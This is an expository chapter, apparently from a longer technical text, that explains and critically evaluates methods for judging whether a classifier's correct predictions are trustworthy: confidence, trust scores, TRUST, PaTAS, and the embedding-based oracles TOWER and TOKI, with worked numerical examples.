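Tung and colleagues tested whether confidence separates trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions, using about 8,000 correct predictions with labels based on human judgement. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.8 or more, 2–29% were untrustworthy, depending on the dataset. Among those below 0.8, 51–92% were trustworthy. High confidence was therefore encouraging, but a tester who discarded every low-confidence prediction would have discarded mostly trustworthy ones.

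These ranges partly reflect how common trustworthy predictions were in each dataset. In a dataset of software issue reports, 98% of predictions were trustworthy, so almost any subset would contain a high share of them. The researchers also varied the confidence threshold and compared the share of trustworthy predictions that fell above it with the share of untrustworthy ones that did. For most datasets, confidence did little better than random guessing. It did slightly better on the issue reports and worse than random on the researchers' own dataset, although that last result depends on only 19 untrustworthy predictions.

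A confidence threshold of 0.9 gave the best balance overall. On posts about mental health, it rejected 73% of the untrustworthy predictions but also 46% of the trustworthy ones. On the researchers' own dataset, about nine in ten untrustworthy predictions passed the threshold.

This is partly because the comparison included only correct predictions. Confidence estimates the chance that a prediction is correct, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to vary with the quality of the evidence among correct predictions.

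Confidence was no more useful for classifiers that detect security vulnerabilities in code. *UNTRUSTVUL* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared the lines that four detectors highlighted with the lines that were vulnerable. It measured overlap as the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in either set. If a detector highlights three lines and one of them is the only vulnerable line, the overlap is 1/3. The correlation between confidence and overlap, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.11 for one detector and between −0.19 and −0.14 for the other three, so overlap for those three tended to be slightly lower when confidence was higher.

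One function in the study opens a file without checking whether someone has redirected it to another file. A detector called LineVul correctly labelled the function vulnerable with almost 100% confidence, but it gave the dangerous line only 8% of the total importance and three irrelevant lines 64%. Another detector, SVulD, was less confident (94%) but gave the dangerous line 32%, more than any other line. These percentages come from the detectors' attention weights, which are one of several ways to explain a neural network, so the comparison depends on how reliable those weights are.

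### Distance from the training data

A classifier's confidence comes from the same computation as its prediction. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a separate check, the trust score, based on the labelled training examples nearest to the input. It takes three steps:

1. In each class, remove a chosen fraction of the training examples that lie in the sparsest regions, since these may be outliers. An example is in a sparse region if its tenth-nearest neighbour is far away.
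2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
3. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose a classifier assigns an input to class A. If the nearest example of A is at a distance of 2 and the nearest example of another class is at 6, the trust score is 6 / 2 = 3. If the distances are instead 5 to A and 2 to the other class, the score is 2 / 5 = 0.4, a warning that the prediction may be wrong. Removing outliers matters because a single mislabelled "A" at a distance of 1 would have raised this score to 2 / 1 = 2 and hidden the warning.

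On five small benchmark datasets, the trust score identified both correct and incorrect predictions better than confidence did, for neural networks and two other kinds of classifier. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image datasets, it gave little or no improvement over confidence, and Jiang and colleagues describe the result for photographs in 100 classes as essentially negative. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) presents a later method that combines information about neighbours with the classifier's own output.

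Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible on that kind of data. This guarantee offers little protection against shortcuts, because the Bayes-optimal classifier for the newsgroup archive would also use the word "Posting", which predicts the class there.

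In *TRUST*, Harikumar and Rana (2025) developed a distance measure for image classifiers that doesn't require searching the training data. Their program changes the image in small steps until the classifier's probability for the predicted class approaches 1, with a penalty for large changes. The altered image stands in for a typical example of the class. The TRUST score is the cosine similarity between the original and altered images in the network's last layer, so a high score means the original was already close to typical.

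The table gives the classifier's accuracy on all test images and on those with the highest TRUST scores.

| Images | All | Top 60% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 92.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue samples) | 83.5% | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| TinyImageNet (selected classes) | 76.3% | 93.3% | 100% |
| ImageNet (100 selected classes) | 85.6% | 87.2% | 92.2% |

With TRUST, accuracy rose steadily as the program kept fewer images, unlike with several older methods. But Dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off, was more accurate on the top 80% of TinyImageNet, at 94.3% compared with 85.4% for TRUST. On CIFAR-10, a training method called LogitNorm, which restrains overconfidence, did slightly better than TRUST on a summary measure of error across all cut-offs, and combining the two did best. The researchers left out TinyImageNet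 classes with accuracy below 60%, so the TinyImageNet results may not extend to harder classes.

A TRUST score can take several seconds per image, and the method works less well with small networks. The score also depends on the features the classifier has learned as typical of each class. For the classifier that labelled snowy pictures "wolf", a wolf in snow would probably score highly because the picture contains snow.

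### Evidence from the training process

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, tried to take account of how the classifier acquired its knowledge. Their system uses subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With *r* pieces of supporting evidence and *s* pieces of opposing evidence, the three parts are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

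Eight pieces of supporting evidence and no opposing evidence give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1, whereas an ordinary probability of 0.5 could mean either no evidence or evenly balanced evidence.

PaTAS runs alongside the neural network and attaches an opinion to each of its parameters. During training, PaTAS treats small corrections to a parameter as supporting evidence and large ones as opposing evidence, and adjusts this evidence for how trustworthy the training labels are. When the network makes a prediction, PaTAS combines the opinions about the input with those about the parameters involved.

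One test of PaTAS used a network trained on images of handwritten digits. A third of the training images were poisoned by adding a small patch to the corner and flipping the labels of the 6s and 9s. Accuracy on clean images would not have revealed the problem, because the network still recognised 97.6% of clean 6s and 98.0% of clean 3s. However, PaTAS gave the predictions for 6s a trust value of 0.503, compared with 0.884 for 3s, because the parameters used to predict 6s had been trained on corrupted data.

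Images of a 6 with the patch also had a trust value of 0.503, although the network got only 1% of them right. Predictions that were almost always right therefore had the same trust value as ones that were almost always wrong. The researchers had told PaTAS which labels and pixels to distrust. When they instead estimated trust in the pixels from the training data, the gap between 3s and 6s remained (0.780 and 0.499), and the estimates for individual pixels perfectly separated patched images from clean ones.

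PaTAS was no better than ordinary confidence at identifying wrong predictions. On clean digits, a randomly chosen correct prediction scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 97.9% of the time with either method. On corrupted images, the figure was 97.4% for confidence and 89.5% for PaTAS. The check for unusual inputs also failed in some settings. After training on pictures of clothing, it was slightly worse than chance at recognising handwritten digits as unusual and close to chance for traffic signs.

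Ouattara and colleagues' trust value estimates whether a prediction is based on reliable data. They state that it is not the probability that the prediction is correct. It is more closely related to the reason for the prediction than confidence is, but reliable data can still contain shortcuts. The newsgroup posts, for example, had genuine headers and correct labels, so PaTAS would have no evidence against a classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

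### Sending doubtful cases to a person

None of these scores measures whether the reason for a prediction is sound, but they can help decide which predictions a person should check. A system can accept predictions that score above a threshold and defer the rest to a human expert, or to a slower model that needs more computation. The threshold can be useful even if the scores are not calibrated, as long as errors tend to fall below it.

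The CIFAR-10 classifier makes about 794 errors on the 10,000 test images. If the system accepts the 60% of predictions with the highest TRUST scores, about 21 errors get through, and people need to review only the other 4,000 images, which contain the remaining 773. For the tissue samples, the same rule would leave an error in about 12% of the accepted cases, which could be far too many for a diagnosis. Harikumar and Rana also found that setting a separate threshold for each class let the system accept about 52% of the CIFAR-10 images at nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 30% for a single threshold.

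Deferral can limit the damage from a shortcut. With a threshold of 0.9, the imaginary classifier that uses only the word "Posting" would defer every post without that word, because its confidence on those posts is 0.60. But it would label a Christian post with "Posting" in the header as atheist with 0.99 confidence, so nobody would review the error.

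## Can word meanings show whether a prediction rests on relevant words?

A person can tell that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but confidence and distance scores don't measure whether a word is relevant. In 2024, Cho and colleagues published TOWER, the first program designed to make this judgement automatically. Its hypothesis is that a correct prediction is trustworthy if the words it is based on are related in meaning to the name of the predicted class. TOWER measures this relatedness with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

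### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers don't know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice can guess that it is a leafy green like spinach, because "spinach" appears in similar sentences.

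A program can make a cruder version of this guess by counting. The table shows how often three context words appeared near each of three other words in Wikipedia.

| Word | Near "pie" | Near "data" | Near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each context word. The arrow for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital", but they point in almost the same direction. Cosine similarity compares only the directions:

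cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two rows and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For "digital" and "information", this gives 12,254,481 / (2,371 × 5,188) = 0.996. For "cherry" and "information", it gives 40,716 / (442 × 5,188) = 0.018. The similarity is highest, at 1, when the arrows point the same way, and it is 0 when they are at right angles. Modern embedding methods learn shorter vectors, often of 200 or 300 numbers, instead of storing raw counts. These numbers can be negative, so the similarity can go down to −1.

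Cho and colleagues report similarities of 0.054 and 0.065 between "Post" and the names of the two newsgroup classes. Both values are close to zero and they differ by only 0.011, so the embedding matches human judgement that the word is hardly related to either class and not clearly closer to one than the other.

Most scores are harder to interpret. A word's vector can depend on how often the word appears as well as on what it means. *Using natural language processing techniques to extract information on the properties* (2019), a study of texts about energetic materials, found that the length of a word's vector depended on the word's frequency. Cosine similarity ignores length, which removes much of this effect but not all.

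A more basic problem is that the same training data can support different similarity scores. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that cosine similarity between learned embeddings can be arbitrary. Some training methods determine only the dot products between two sets of vectors, such as those for shoppers and those for the items they buy. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first number in every item's vector by 10 and divide the first number in every shopper's vector by 10, the dot products stay the same. But the two items' vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their similarity rises to 0.98. A score of 0.3 can therefore mean different things in different embeddings.

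### From an explanation to a verdict

TOWER takes a prediction and turns it into a verdict in five steps:

1. Run LIME to get the words behind the prediction, with their importance scores.
2. Filter the words. LIME scores every word in the text, including words that barely mattered and words that counted against the prediction.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each remaining word and the name of the predicted class.
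4. Compare each similarity with a threshold to decide whether the word is related to the class. A score in a band between "related" and "unrelated" is "undefined".
5. Combine the results for the words into one verdict on the prediction.

Cho and colleagues tried five embedding methods and learned a separate threshold for each, so they did not have to assume that a given score means the same thing in every embedding. They learned the thresholds from 64,000 word pairs, with synonyms as the examples of related words. Scores close to the boundary fall in an undefined band, which avoids forcing a decision on them.

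The choice of synonyms creates a different problem, because a word can be excellent evidence for a class without being a synonym of its name. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish similarity from relatedness. Coffee is almost nothing like a cup, but the words are related because people drink coffee from cups. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a test of embeddings, around this distinction. In it, "vanish" and "disappear" have a similarity of 9.8 out of 10, but pairs that are merely associated, such as "Freud" and "psychology", have low ratings. Yet a mention of Freud is a good reason to classify an article as psychology. If synonyms usually score higher than associated words, a threshold learned from synonyms will be too strict and may reject that reason.

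Cho and colleagues tried three ways of combining the results for individual words into a verdict. The example below uses made-up rules and numbers to show how much this choice can matter. The classifier has correctly labelled a post "atheism". A similarity of at least 0.30 counts as related, one below 0.20 as unrelated, and anything in between as undefined.

| Word | Importance | Similarity to "atheism" | Result |
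|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | 0.35 | 0.05 | Unrelated |
| God | 0.15 | 0.40 | Related |
| belief | 0.10 | 0.35 | Related |
| argument | 0.05 | 0.25 | Undefined |

- **Majority vote:** two words are related and one is unrelated, so the prediction is trustworthy.
- **Average similarity:** the four similarities average 0.26, which is in the undefined band, so there is no verdict.
- **Vote weighted by importance:** the related words have a total importance of 0.25, compared with 0.35 for the unrelated word, so the prediction is untrustworthy.

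Only the weighted vote accounts for how strongly the classifier relied on "Posting". It also depends most on LIME's scores, since moving 0.06 of importance from "Posting" to "God" would reverse its verdict. That change would not affect the majority vote, but the majority vote would give a header word that decided the prediction the same weight as a word that barely affected it.

### Testing TOWER on deliberately damaged models

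TOWER can be configured in many ways, using different embeddings, thresholds and combining rules. To choose a configuration without human labels, Cho and colleagues trained about 1,600 models on data with four kinds of noise, in varying amounts. They assumed that a model trained on noisier data would be less trustworthy, so a good oracle should give it lower scores. They ran 96 configurations of TOWER and chose the one whose scores fell most steeply as the noise increased.

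With this configuration, the scores fell clearly when the researchers planted sentences specific to one class in the training texts, but barely fell when they removed words. Cho and colleagues conclude that TOWER can detect a loss of trustworthiness as noise increases.

The fall is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the researchers chose the configuration for its steep fall. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, a guide for scientists, calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". If none of the 96 configurations responded to noise, and their slopes were independent and normally distributed around zero, the steepest fall would still be about 2.5 standard deviations from zero on average. The real configurations shared embeddings and models, so their slopes were not independent, and the bias would be smaller but in the same direction.

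*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that general warnings against using data twice are too broad. It quotes a narrower condition from earlier work, which says that selection invalidates a test when the test statistic would depend on the selection criteria if there were no real effect. TOWER's experiment meets this condition because the researchers chose the configuration by its slope and then reported that slope as the result. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the configuration on half of the models and reporting its slopes on the other half.

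The difference between the kinds of noise is easier to interpret. If a sentence appears only in texts of one class, a classifier can use it as a shortcut, much like "Posting", and LIME can then list the sentence's words in the explanation. If those words are unrelated to the class name, TOWER's score should fall.

Removing words doesn't create a shortcut in the same way. A classifier trained on religious posts with a third of the words missing has less to learn from and may make more mistakes, but can still recognise Christian posts by words such as "church" and "Jesus". Its correct predictions would then rest on good reasons, and TOWER would be right not to lower the classifier's score. The flat slopes alone therefore don't show whether TOWER missed a loss of trustworthiness or there was little to find.

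### Comparing TOWER with human judgement

Cho and colleagues also tested TOWER against 328 predictions, of which people had labelled 293 trustworthy, 21 untrustworthy and 14 undefined. This is a better test than the noise experiment because the researchers had chosen the configuration without using these labels.

TOWER caught 10 of the 21 predictions that people had labelled untrustworthy, a recall of 0.48. Its precision was 0.14, meaning that people had also labelled 14% of the predictions it called untrustworthy as untrustworthy. So it must have called about 71 predictions untrustworthy, and about 60 of those warnings were false.

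The paper counts 63 definite errors, in which TOWER and the human label gave opposite verdicts. TOWER missed only 11 untrustworthy predictions, so at least 52 of these errors must be trustworthy predictions that it rejected. This fits the estimate of about 60 false warnings from the precision, particularly as a few of those warnings may have been for predictions that people labelled undefined. TOWER therefore rejected about a fifth of the trustworthy predictions.

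The warnings were still better than chance. Among 71 predictions picked at random from the 328, about 4 or 5 would be untrustworthy on average, compared with 10 among TOWER's 71 warnings. Someone who read only the explanations that TOWER flagged would read about a fifth of the total and find about half of the untrustworthy predictions. The other 11 would be among the 257 explanations left unread. This makes TOWER poorly suited to ruling out shortcuts, although it might help a developer who only wants a few examples to investigate.

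The recall is also very uncertain because there are so few untrustworthy predictions. With 10 of 21 detected, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 68%. Overall accuracy would be even less informative, because an oracle that approved every prediction would agree with the human label 89% of the time without ever finding a shortcut.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that TOWER was not effective on the human-labelled data but still describe their hypothesis as valid and promising. It is fair to call it promising, since the warnings contained more untrustworthy predictions than chance would explain, but calling it valid is harder to defend because most of the warnings were false and the noise experiment was circular.

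### Why relevant words can look irrelevant

TOWER compares each word with the name of a class, which is a very short description of the class. A post on medicine might mention a scalpel, a nurse and an anaesthetic, which are good evidence for the topic but not near-synonyms of "medicine". If these words' similarities to the name fall below the threshold, TOWER will reject a sound prediction. Tung and colleagues later tried to address this with the keyword lists in their program TOKI.

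Class names can also be ambiguous. The 20 Newsgroups collection includes posts about Microsoft Windows, but an embedding with one vector for each word uses the same vector for the software and for panes of glass. Some newer models, such as BERT, give a word different vectors in different sentences. That can help with the words in a post, but a class name has no surrounding sentence to show which meaning applies.

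In sentiment analysis, the class names are especially vague. "Slow" is a good reason to label a laptop review negative, but the word itself doesn't mean "negative", and in a review of a slow cooker it may be neutral. "Positive" has other meanings in medicine, mathematics and photography, and an embedding trained on general text will reflect all of them.

Opposites cause errors in the other direction. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". People use these words in nearly the same sentences, so a method that learns from context gives them similar vectors. "Positive" and "negative" probably have similar vectors too. An oracle could then accept "excellent" as a reason for a negative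 prediction, because words related to one class name would also be related to the other.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on building a large graph of Turkish synonyms, reports that later studies have also found this weakness in the embeddings of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It concludes that a simple similarity threshold is an unreliable way to find synonyms. The same objection applies to TOWER's thresholds, at least for classes that are opposites.

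Mrkšić and colleagues developed a way to repair existing vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms. Their program moves the vectors to reduce a total penalty with three parts. One part penalizes synonyms for being far apart, and another penalizes each vector for moving away from its original neighbours. The part for antonyms is

Σ max(0, 1 − d(*u*, *w*)), where d(*u*, *w*) = 1 − cos(*u*, *w*)

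If two antonyms have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their distance is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.8. The penalty falls to zero when the vectors are at right angles. The program runs in less than two minutes on a laptop, and it raised the correlation between GloVe's similarities and the human ratings in SimLex-999 from 0.41 to 0.58. Afterwards, all five nearest neighbours of "expensive" related to high prices or the ability to pay them.

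This repair might help TOWER distinguish "positive" from "negative", but it would not necessarily help with topics. A topic classifier depends on relatedness, and Mrkšić and colleagues do not expect vectors adjusted for similarity to be better at measuring it. An oracle has to accept "scalpel" as support for a prediction of "medicine" but reject "excellent" as support for a prediction of "negative", even though people use both "excellent" and "negative" to evaluate things. A single measure of closeness may not handle both cases well.

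LIME scores each word separately, so the explanation TOWER checks omits phrases that can matter to the verdict. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The food was not good" negative because of the words "not" and "good". A person reading the sentence would approve. In the explanation, however, "not" has no clear connection to either class, and "good" appears to support the wrong one. TOWER might therefore reject the prediction. It might also correctly approve it for the wrong reason, because the vector for "good" is close to the one for "negative". Better word vectors would not solve this, because TOWER would still have only a list of separate words.

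The noise experiment could not reveal most of these problems. An oracle can easily detect a planted sentence because its words are unrelated to the class. Real explanations contain many words whose relevance depends on the context, such as "slow". Most of TOWER's errors on the human-labelled data were false alarms about sound predictions, and choosing a configuration that reacts strongly to noise does not necessarily prevent these.

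The two experiments also measured different things, since the amount of noise describes a whole model and each human label describes a single prediction. A model trained on texts with a few planted sentences may still base most of its predictions on relevant words, so its average score does not show whether the oracle rejected the right predictions. A more direct test would plant a known shortcut, find which predictions change when the planted words are removed, and check whether the oracle rejects those predictions and approves the rest.

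## Does learning each class's keywords make the check work?

TOWER compared each word in an explanation with the name of the predicted class, which is probably one reason it rejected so many trustworthy predictions. Tung and colleagues' program, TOKI, learns a list of keywords for each class from the classifier's training data and checks explanations against that list. On the researchers' own test set, TOKI caught about 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions and wrongly rejected about 14 of the 226 trustworthy ones. TOKI did much better than a check based on the classifier's confidence, but about half of the predictions it rejected were trustworthy.

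### Learning the keywords

TOKI builds its list for a class in four steps:

1. Find training texts that the classifier correctly assigns to the class, and compute an explanation for each prediction.
2. Pool the words that contributed to these predictions.
3. Group the pooled words into clusters of words with similar embeddings.
4. Keep the clusters that lie close to the name of the class. The words in them are the keywords.

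Suppose a newsgroup classifier has "medicine" as one of its classes, and a cluster needs a similarity of at least 0.30 to the class name. The pooled words might form the clusters below. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Cluster | Similarity to "medicine" | Kept as keywords |
|---|---|---|
| surgeon, surgery, hospital, nurse | 0.52 | Yes |
| disease, infection, symptoms | 0.47 | Yes |
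| think, know, guess | 0.14 | No |
| posting, host, subject | 0.06 | No |

Clustering lets a word qualify as a keyword because of the other words in its cluster. If "nurse" had a similarity of only 0.27 to "medicine", it would fail the threshold by itself, but it would still become a keyword because it is grouped with "surgeon" and "hospital".

### From keywords to a verdict

To judge a new prediction, TOKI matches each word *w* in the explanation with the nearest word in the pool for the predicted class. If *P* is the pool, the nearest word is

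nearest(*w*) = the word *p* in *P* with the highest cos(*w*, *p*)

If the nearest word is a keyword, TOKI counts *w* as related to the class. Otherwise, it counts *w* as unrelated. It then adds up the importance scores on each side:

*R* = Σ importance(*w*) over the related words

*U* = Σ importance(*w*) over the unrelated words

The prediction is trustworthy if *R* is greater than *U*.

In the example, the classifier has correctly labelled a post "medicine", and the explanation contains four words.

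| Word | Importance | Similarity to "medicine" | Nearest pooled word | TOKI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scalpel | 0.20 | 0.22 | surgeon | Related |
| Posting | 0.15 | 0.04 | posting | Unrelated |
| anaesthetic | 0.12 | 0.34 | surgery | Related |
| wonder | 0.05 | 0.12 | guess | Unrelated |

The related words have a total importance of 0.32 and the unrelated words 0.20, so TOKI labels the prediction trustworthy. An oracle that compared each word directly with "medicine", using the same threshold of 0.30, would count only "anaesthetic" as related. The totals would then be 0.12 for related words and 0.40 for unrelated words, and the oracle would reject a sound prediction because it treated "scalpel" as unrelated.

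The discarded clusters are useful too, because TOKI can check whether "scalpel" is closer to the hospital words or to the header words without having to determine whether a similarity of 0.22 is high in absolute terms. This partly avoids the problem that the same cosine similarity can mean different things in different embeddings. TOKI still needs a threshold to choose the clusters, and one mistake in that choice can affect many words at once.

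### What keywords cannot fix

The nearest-word rule always finds a match, even for a word unlike anything in the pool. Unless the program also requires a minimum similarity, "guitar" could count as related to medicine only because it is slightly closer to "surgeon" than to "host".

The pool also comes from the classifier being tested. If a classifier recognised medical posts only by their headers, the pool would contain little except header words, and no cluster would be close to "medicine". TOKI would rightly reject every prediction, and the empty keyword list would itself be a warning. A classifier that only partly relies on headers is harder to judge. Its pool may lack some good medical words because the classifier rarely uses them, so TOKI could match those words with the wrong cluster when they do appear.

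A shortcut would pass TOKI's check if its words were related in meaning to the class. Suppose many of the medical posts in the training data come from a few doctors whose signatures mention a hospital or a school of medicine. A classifier could recognise the signatures and ignore the messages. Its explanations would contain "hospital" and "medicine" and would pass the check, although the classifier might fail on posts by anyone else.

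Class names still matter because TOKI uses them to choose the clusters. For product reviews, words such as "slow", "broken" and "refund" might form a sensible cluster that is not especially close to "negative". Opposites can still cause errors, because the pooled word nearest to "excellent" may be "terrible".

### How the benchmark got its labels

Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on correct predictions from several datasets. People contributed to all the labels, but in some parts of the benchmark nobody directly judged whether the prediction was trustworthy.

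Two parts use existing collections in which annotators highlighted the words that justified a label. CAMS contains social media posts about mental health, labelled with the cause of the writer's distress, and HateXplain contains posts labelled for hate speech. Tung and colleagues compared the highlights with the model's explanations and used the overlap to label each prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that agreement with human highlights is a common proxy for plausibility.

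This proxy can go wrong in several ways. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) points out that a mismatch with human highlights may come from a poor explanation method, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. Using only correct predictions helps with model inaccuracy but not with the other two causes.

A model may have good reasons for a prediction even if they differ from the annotator's. Suppose someone writes that they lost their job and can't pay the rent, and the annotator highlights "lost their job". A classifier that attributes the distress to work mainly because of the word "rent" has used relevant evidence, but that evidence doesn't overlap with the highlight. If TOKI approved the prediction, the benchmark would count that as an error. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to this kind of scoring in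 general, because comparing a model's explanation with a single human one ignores other valid explanations, and especially for ambiguous or subjective tasks. Judging hate speech or the cause of someone's distress is often both ambiguous and subjective.

Errors in the explanations are more serious because they can make TOKI look better than it is. Suppose the classifier relies on a stray word such as "edit", but LIME mistakenly gives the highest score to "job". The explanation overlaps with the annotator's highlight, so the benchmark labels the prediction trustworthy. If TOKI uses the same explanation, it also labels the prediction trustworthy, because "job" is related to the class. Its verdict counts as correct even though the classifier relied on a shortcut. The results on these two datasets therefore measure how well TOKI reproduces human judgements of explanations, and they can't show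 how often it detects what the classifier used.

The software issue reports come from 38 open-source projects. A classifier had sorted them into bugs and other issues, and three researchers rated the explanations for 3,090 of its predictions. For each prediction, they saw an explanation from LIME beside one from SHAP, a related method that can score groups of words together. They judged whether the highlighted words were related to the prediction, were unambiguous, captured the context and gave insight into how the classifier had reached its result.

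These ratings come from people who read the explanations, but the raters often disagreed. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of the ratings' reliability, was below 0.6, the usual minimum for a satisfactory value, and the correlations between pairs of raters were mostly weak. Only about 2% of the issue predictions in TOKI's benchmark count as untrustworthy, so slightly stricter ratings could easily have doubled that share, which would change any estimate of how many untrustworthy predictions TOKI catches.

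The raters also preferred SHAP. On a scale from −4 to 4, its explanations had a median rating of 2.67, compared with 2.00 for LIME's, mainly because groups of words are less ambiguous and preserve more context. The two methods differed little in whether their words were related to the prediction, which is what TOKI checks. So an explanation method that people find clearer won't necessarily change TOKI's verdicts much.

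Some wrong predictions also had plausible explanations. About 20% of the classifier's wrong predictions had an average rating above 3, even though the raters could see the correct answer. An issue report that is not about a bug can still contain "error" and "crash", which look like good reasons to classify it as a bug. This supports Tung and colleagues' decision to leave wrong predictions out of the test, since relevant words alone don't show that a prediction is right.

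Another part of the benchmark builds on a 2018 experiment by Dong Nguyen. According to *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, participants in that experiment saw a text with its most important words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. The task resembles what TOKI does, because people can guess more easily if the highlighted words point to the class. But participants also saw the rest of the text, so they could guess correctly even when the highlights were useless.

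The researchers' own set has 245 predictions, 226 trustworthy and 19 untrustworthy. It has fewer untrustworthy examples than any other source discussed here, but it is the easiest to interpret because the numbers of correct and false warnings can be worked out.

### Why high accuracy can mean little

The table shows approximate counts for the researchers' own set.

| | Trustworthy according to people | Untrustworthy according to people |
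|---|---|---|
| TOKI approves | 212 | 5 |
| TOKI rejects | 14 | 14 |

TOKI's verdicts match people's on 212 + 14 = 226 of the 245 predictions, an accuracy of 0.922. An oracle that approved every prediction would have the same accuracy, because 226 of the predictions are trustworthy, but it would detect no shortcuts.

To avoid this problem, Tung and colleagues also report results for the two kinds of prediction separately. Sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that the oracle approves, here 212 / 226 = 0.94. Specificity is the share of untrustworthy predictions that it rejects, here 14 / 19 = 0.74. The G-mean combines them:

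G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity) = √(0.94 × 0.74) = 0.83

The oracle that approves everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its G-mean is 0. By this measure, TOKI is clearly better. The confidence baseline, which approves a prediction if the classifier's confidence is high enough, approved about nine in ten of the untrustworthy predictions on this set, so its G-mean could not have been much more than 0.3 even if it had approved every trustworthy one.

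On the issue reports, TOKI's accuracy was 0.958, lower than the 0.980 that approving every prediction would have scored. That is 42 wrong verdicts per 1,000 predictions for TOKI, compared with 20 for approving everything.

These two figures also limit how many of TOKI's warnings can have been right. Compared with approving everything, TOKI gains one correct verdict for each untrustworthy prediction it catches and loses one for each trustworthy prediction it rejects. It ends up 22 behind per 1,000 predictions, so its false warnings must outnumber its correct ones by 22. At best, TOKI caught all 20 untrustworthy predictions and raised 42 false warnings, so no more than about a third of its warnings can have been right. Its sensitivity was still high, between 0.96 and 0.98, but false warnings outnumbered correct ones because there were 49 trustworthy predictions for every untrustworthy one.

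The next table shows how this imbalance affects the results if TOKI's sensitivity and specificity stay the same as on the researchers' own set and only the share of untrustworthy predictions changes.

| Untrustworthy predictions | TOKI's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything | TOKI's warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 20% |
| 8% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 75% |
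| 50% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 92% |

TOKI's accuracy falls from the top row to the bottom, even though its warnings become more reliable and its G-mean stays at 0.83. A tester who compared two classifiers by TOKI's accuracy could therefore conclude that TOKI works better on the one where most warnings are false.

On the researchers' own set, TOKI raised one false alarm for each untrustworthy prediction it caught. That is worthwhile if missing a shortcut is worse than reading one explanation unnecessarily, which is true of most serious uses. On the issue reports, it raised at least two false alarms for each catch, so a missed shortcut would have to do more harm to justify the extra reading.

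The specificity is also uncertain. TOKI caught 14 of 19 untrustworthy predictions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 88%, so it might miss anywhere from about one in eight to about half of such predictions. Anyone using it to test a whole model would have to correct their estimates for these errors.

### The claim of 142% higher accuracy

Tung and colleagues claim in their abstract that TOKI achieves 142% higher accuracy than the confidence baseline. In their results, however, the average accuracy over the datasets is about 0.92 for TOKI and 0.77 for the baseline, a difference of 15 percentage points, or an increase of about 19%. A 142% increase on 0.77 would give an accuracy of 1.86, which is above the maximum of 1.

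The 142% figure may refer to another measure. On the researchers' own set, TOKI's G-mean was about 150% higher than the highest the baseline could have had. But on the mental health posts, the baseline approved 54% of the trustworthy predictions and rejected 73% of the untrustworthy ones, for a G-mean of 0.63. Even a perfect oracle would improve on that by only 59%. An increase of 142% in G-mean is therefore possible on some datasets but not on all.

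The confidence baseline gave the wrong verdict on about 23% of predictions and TOKI on about 8%, or roughly a third as many. That is a substantial improvement, although confidence is an easy baseline to beat.

### Comparing TOKI with TOWER

A better test of the keyword lists is to compare TOKI with TOWER, which has none.

| | TOWER | TOKI, on the researchers' own set |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy predictions caught | 10 of 21 (48%) | About 14 of 19 (74%) |
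| Trustworthy predictions rejected | About a fifth | About 14 of 226 (6%) |
| Warnings that were right | 14% | About 50% |

The first row is weak evidence, because the confidence intervals for 10 of 21 and 14 of 19 overlap. The difference in false alarms is much too large to be chance. It also fits how the keyword lists work, since they let the oracle accept words such as "scalpel".

The comparison is still rough. TOWER's test set included 14 predictions that people had labelled undefined, while TOKI's had none. Removing ambiguous predictions makes the task easier. The programs also combine the evidence differently, so the keywords may not explain the whole difference in results.

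### Test inputs from TOKI's word lists

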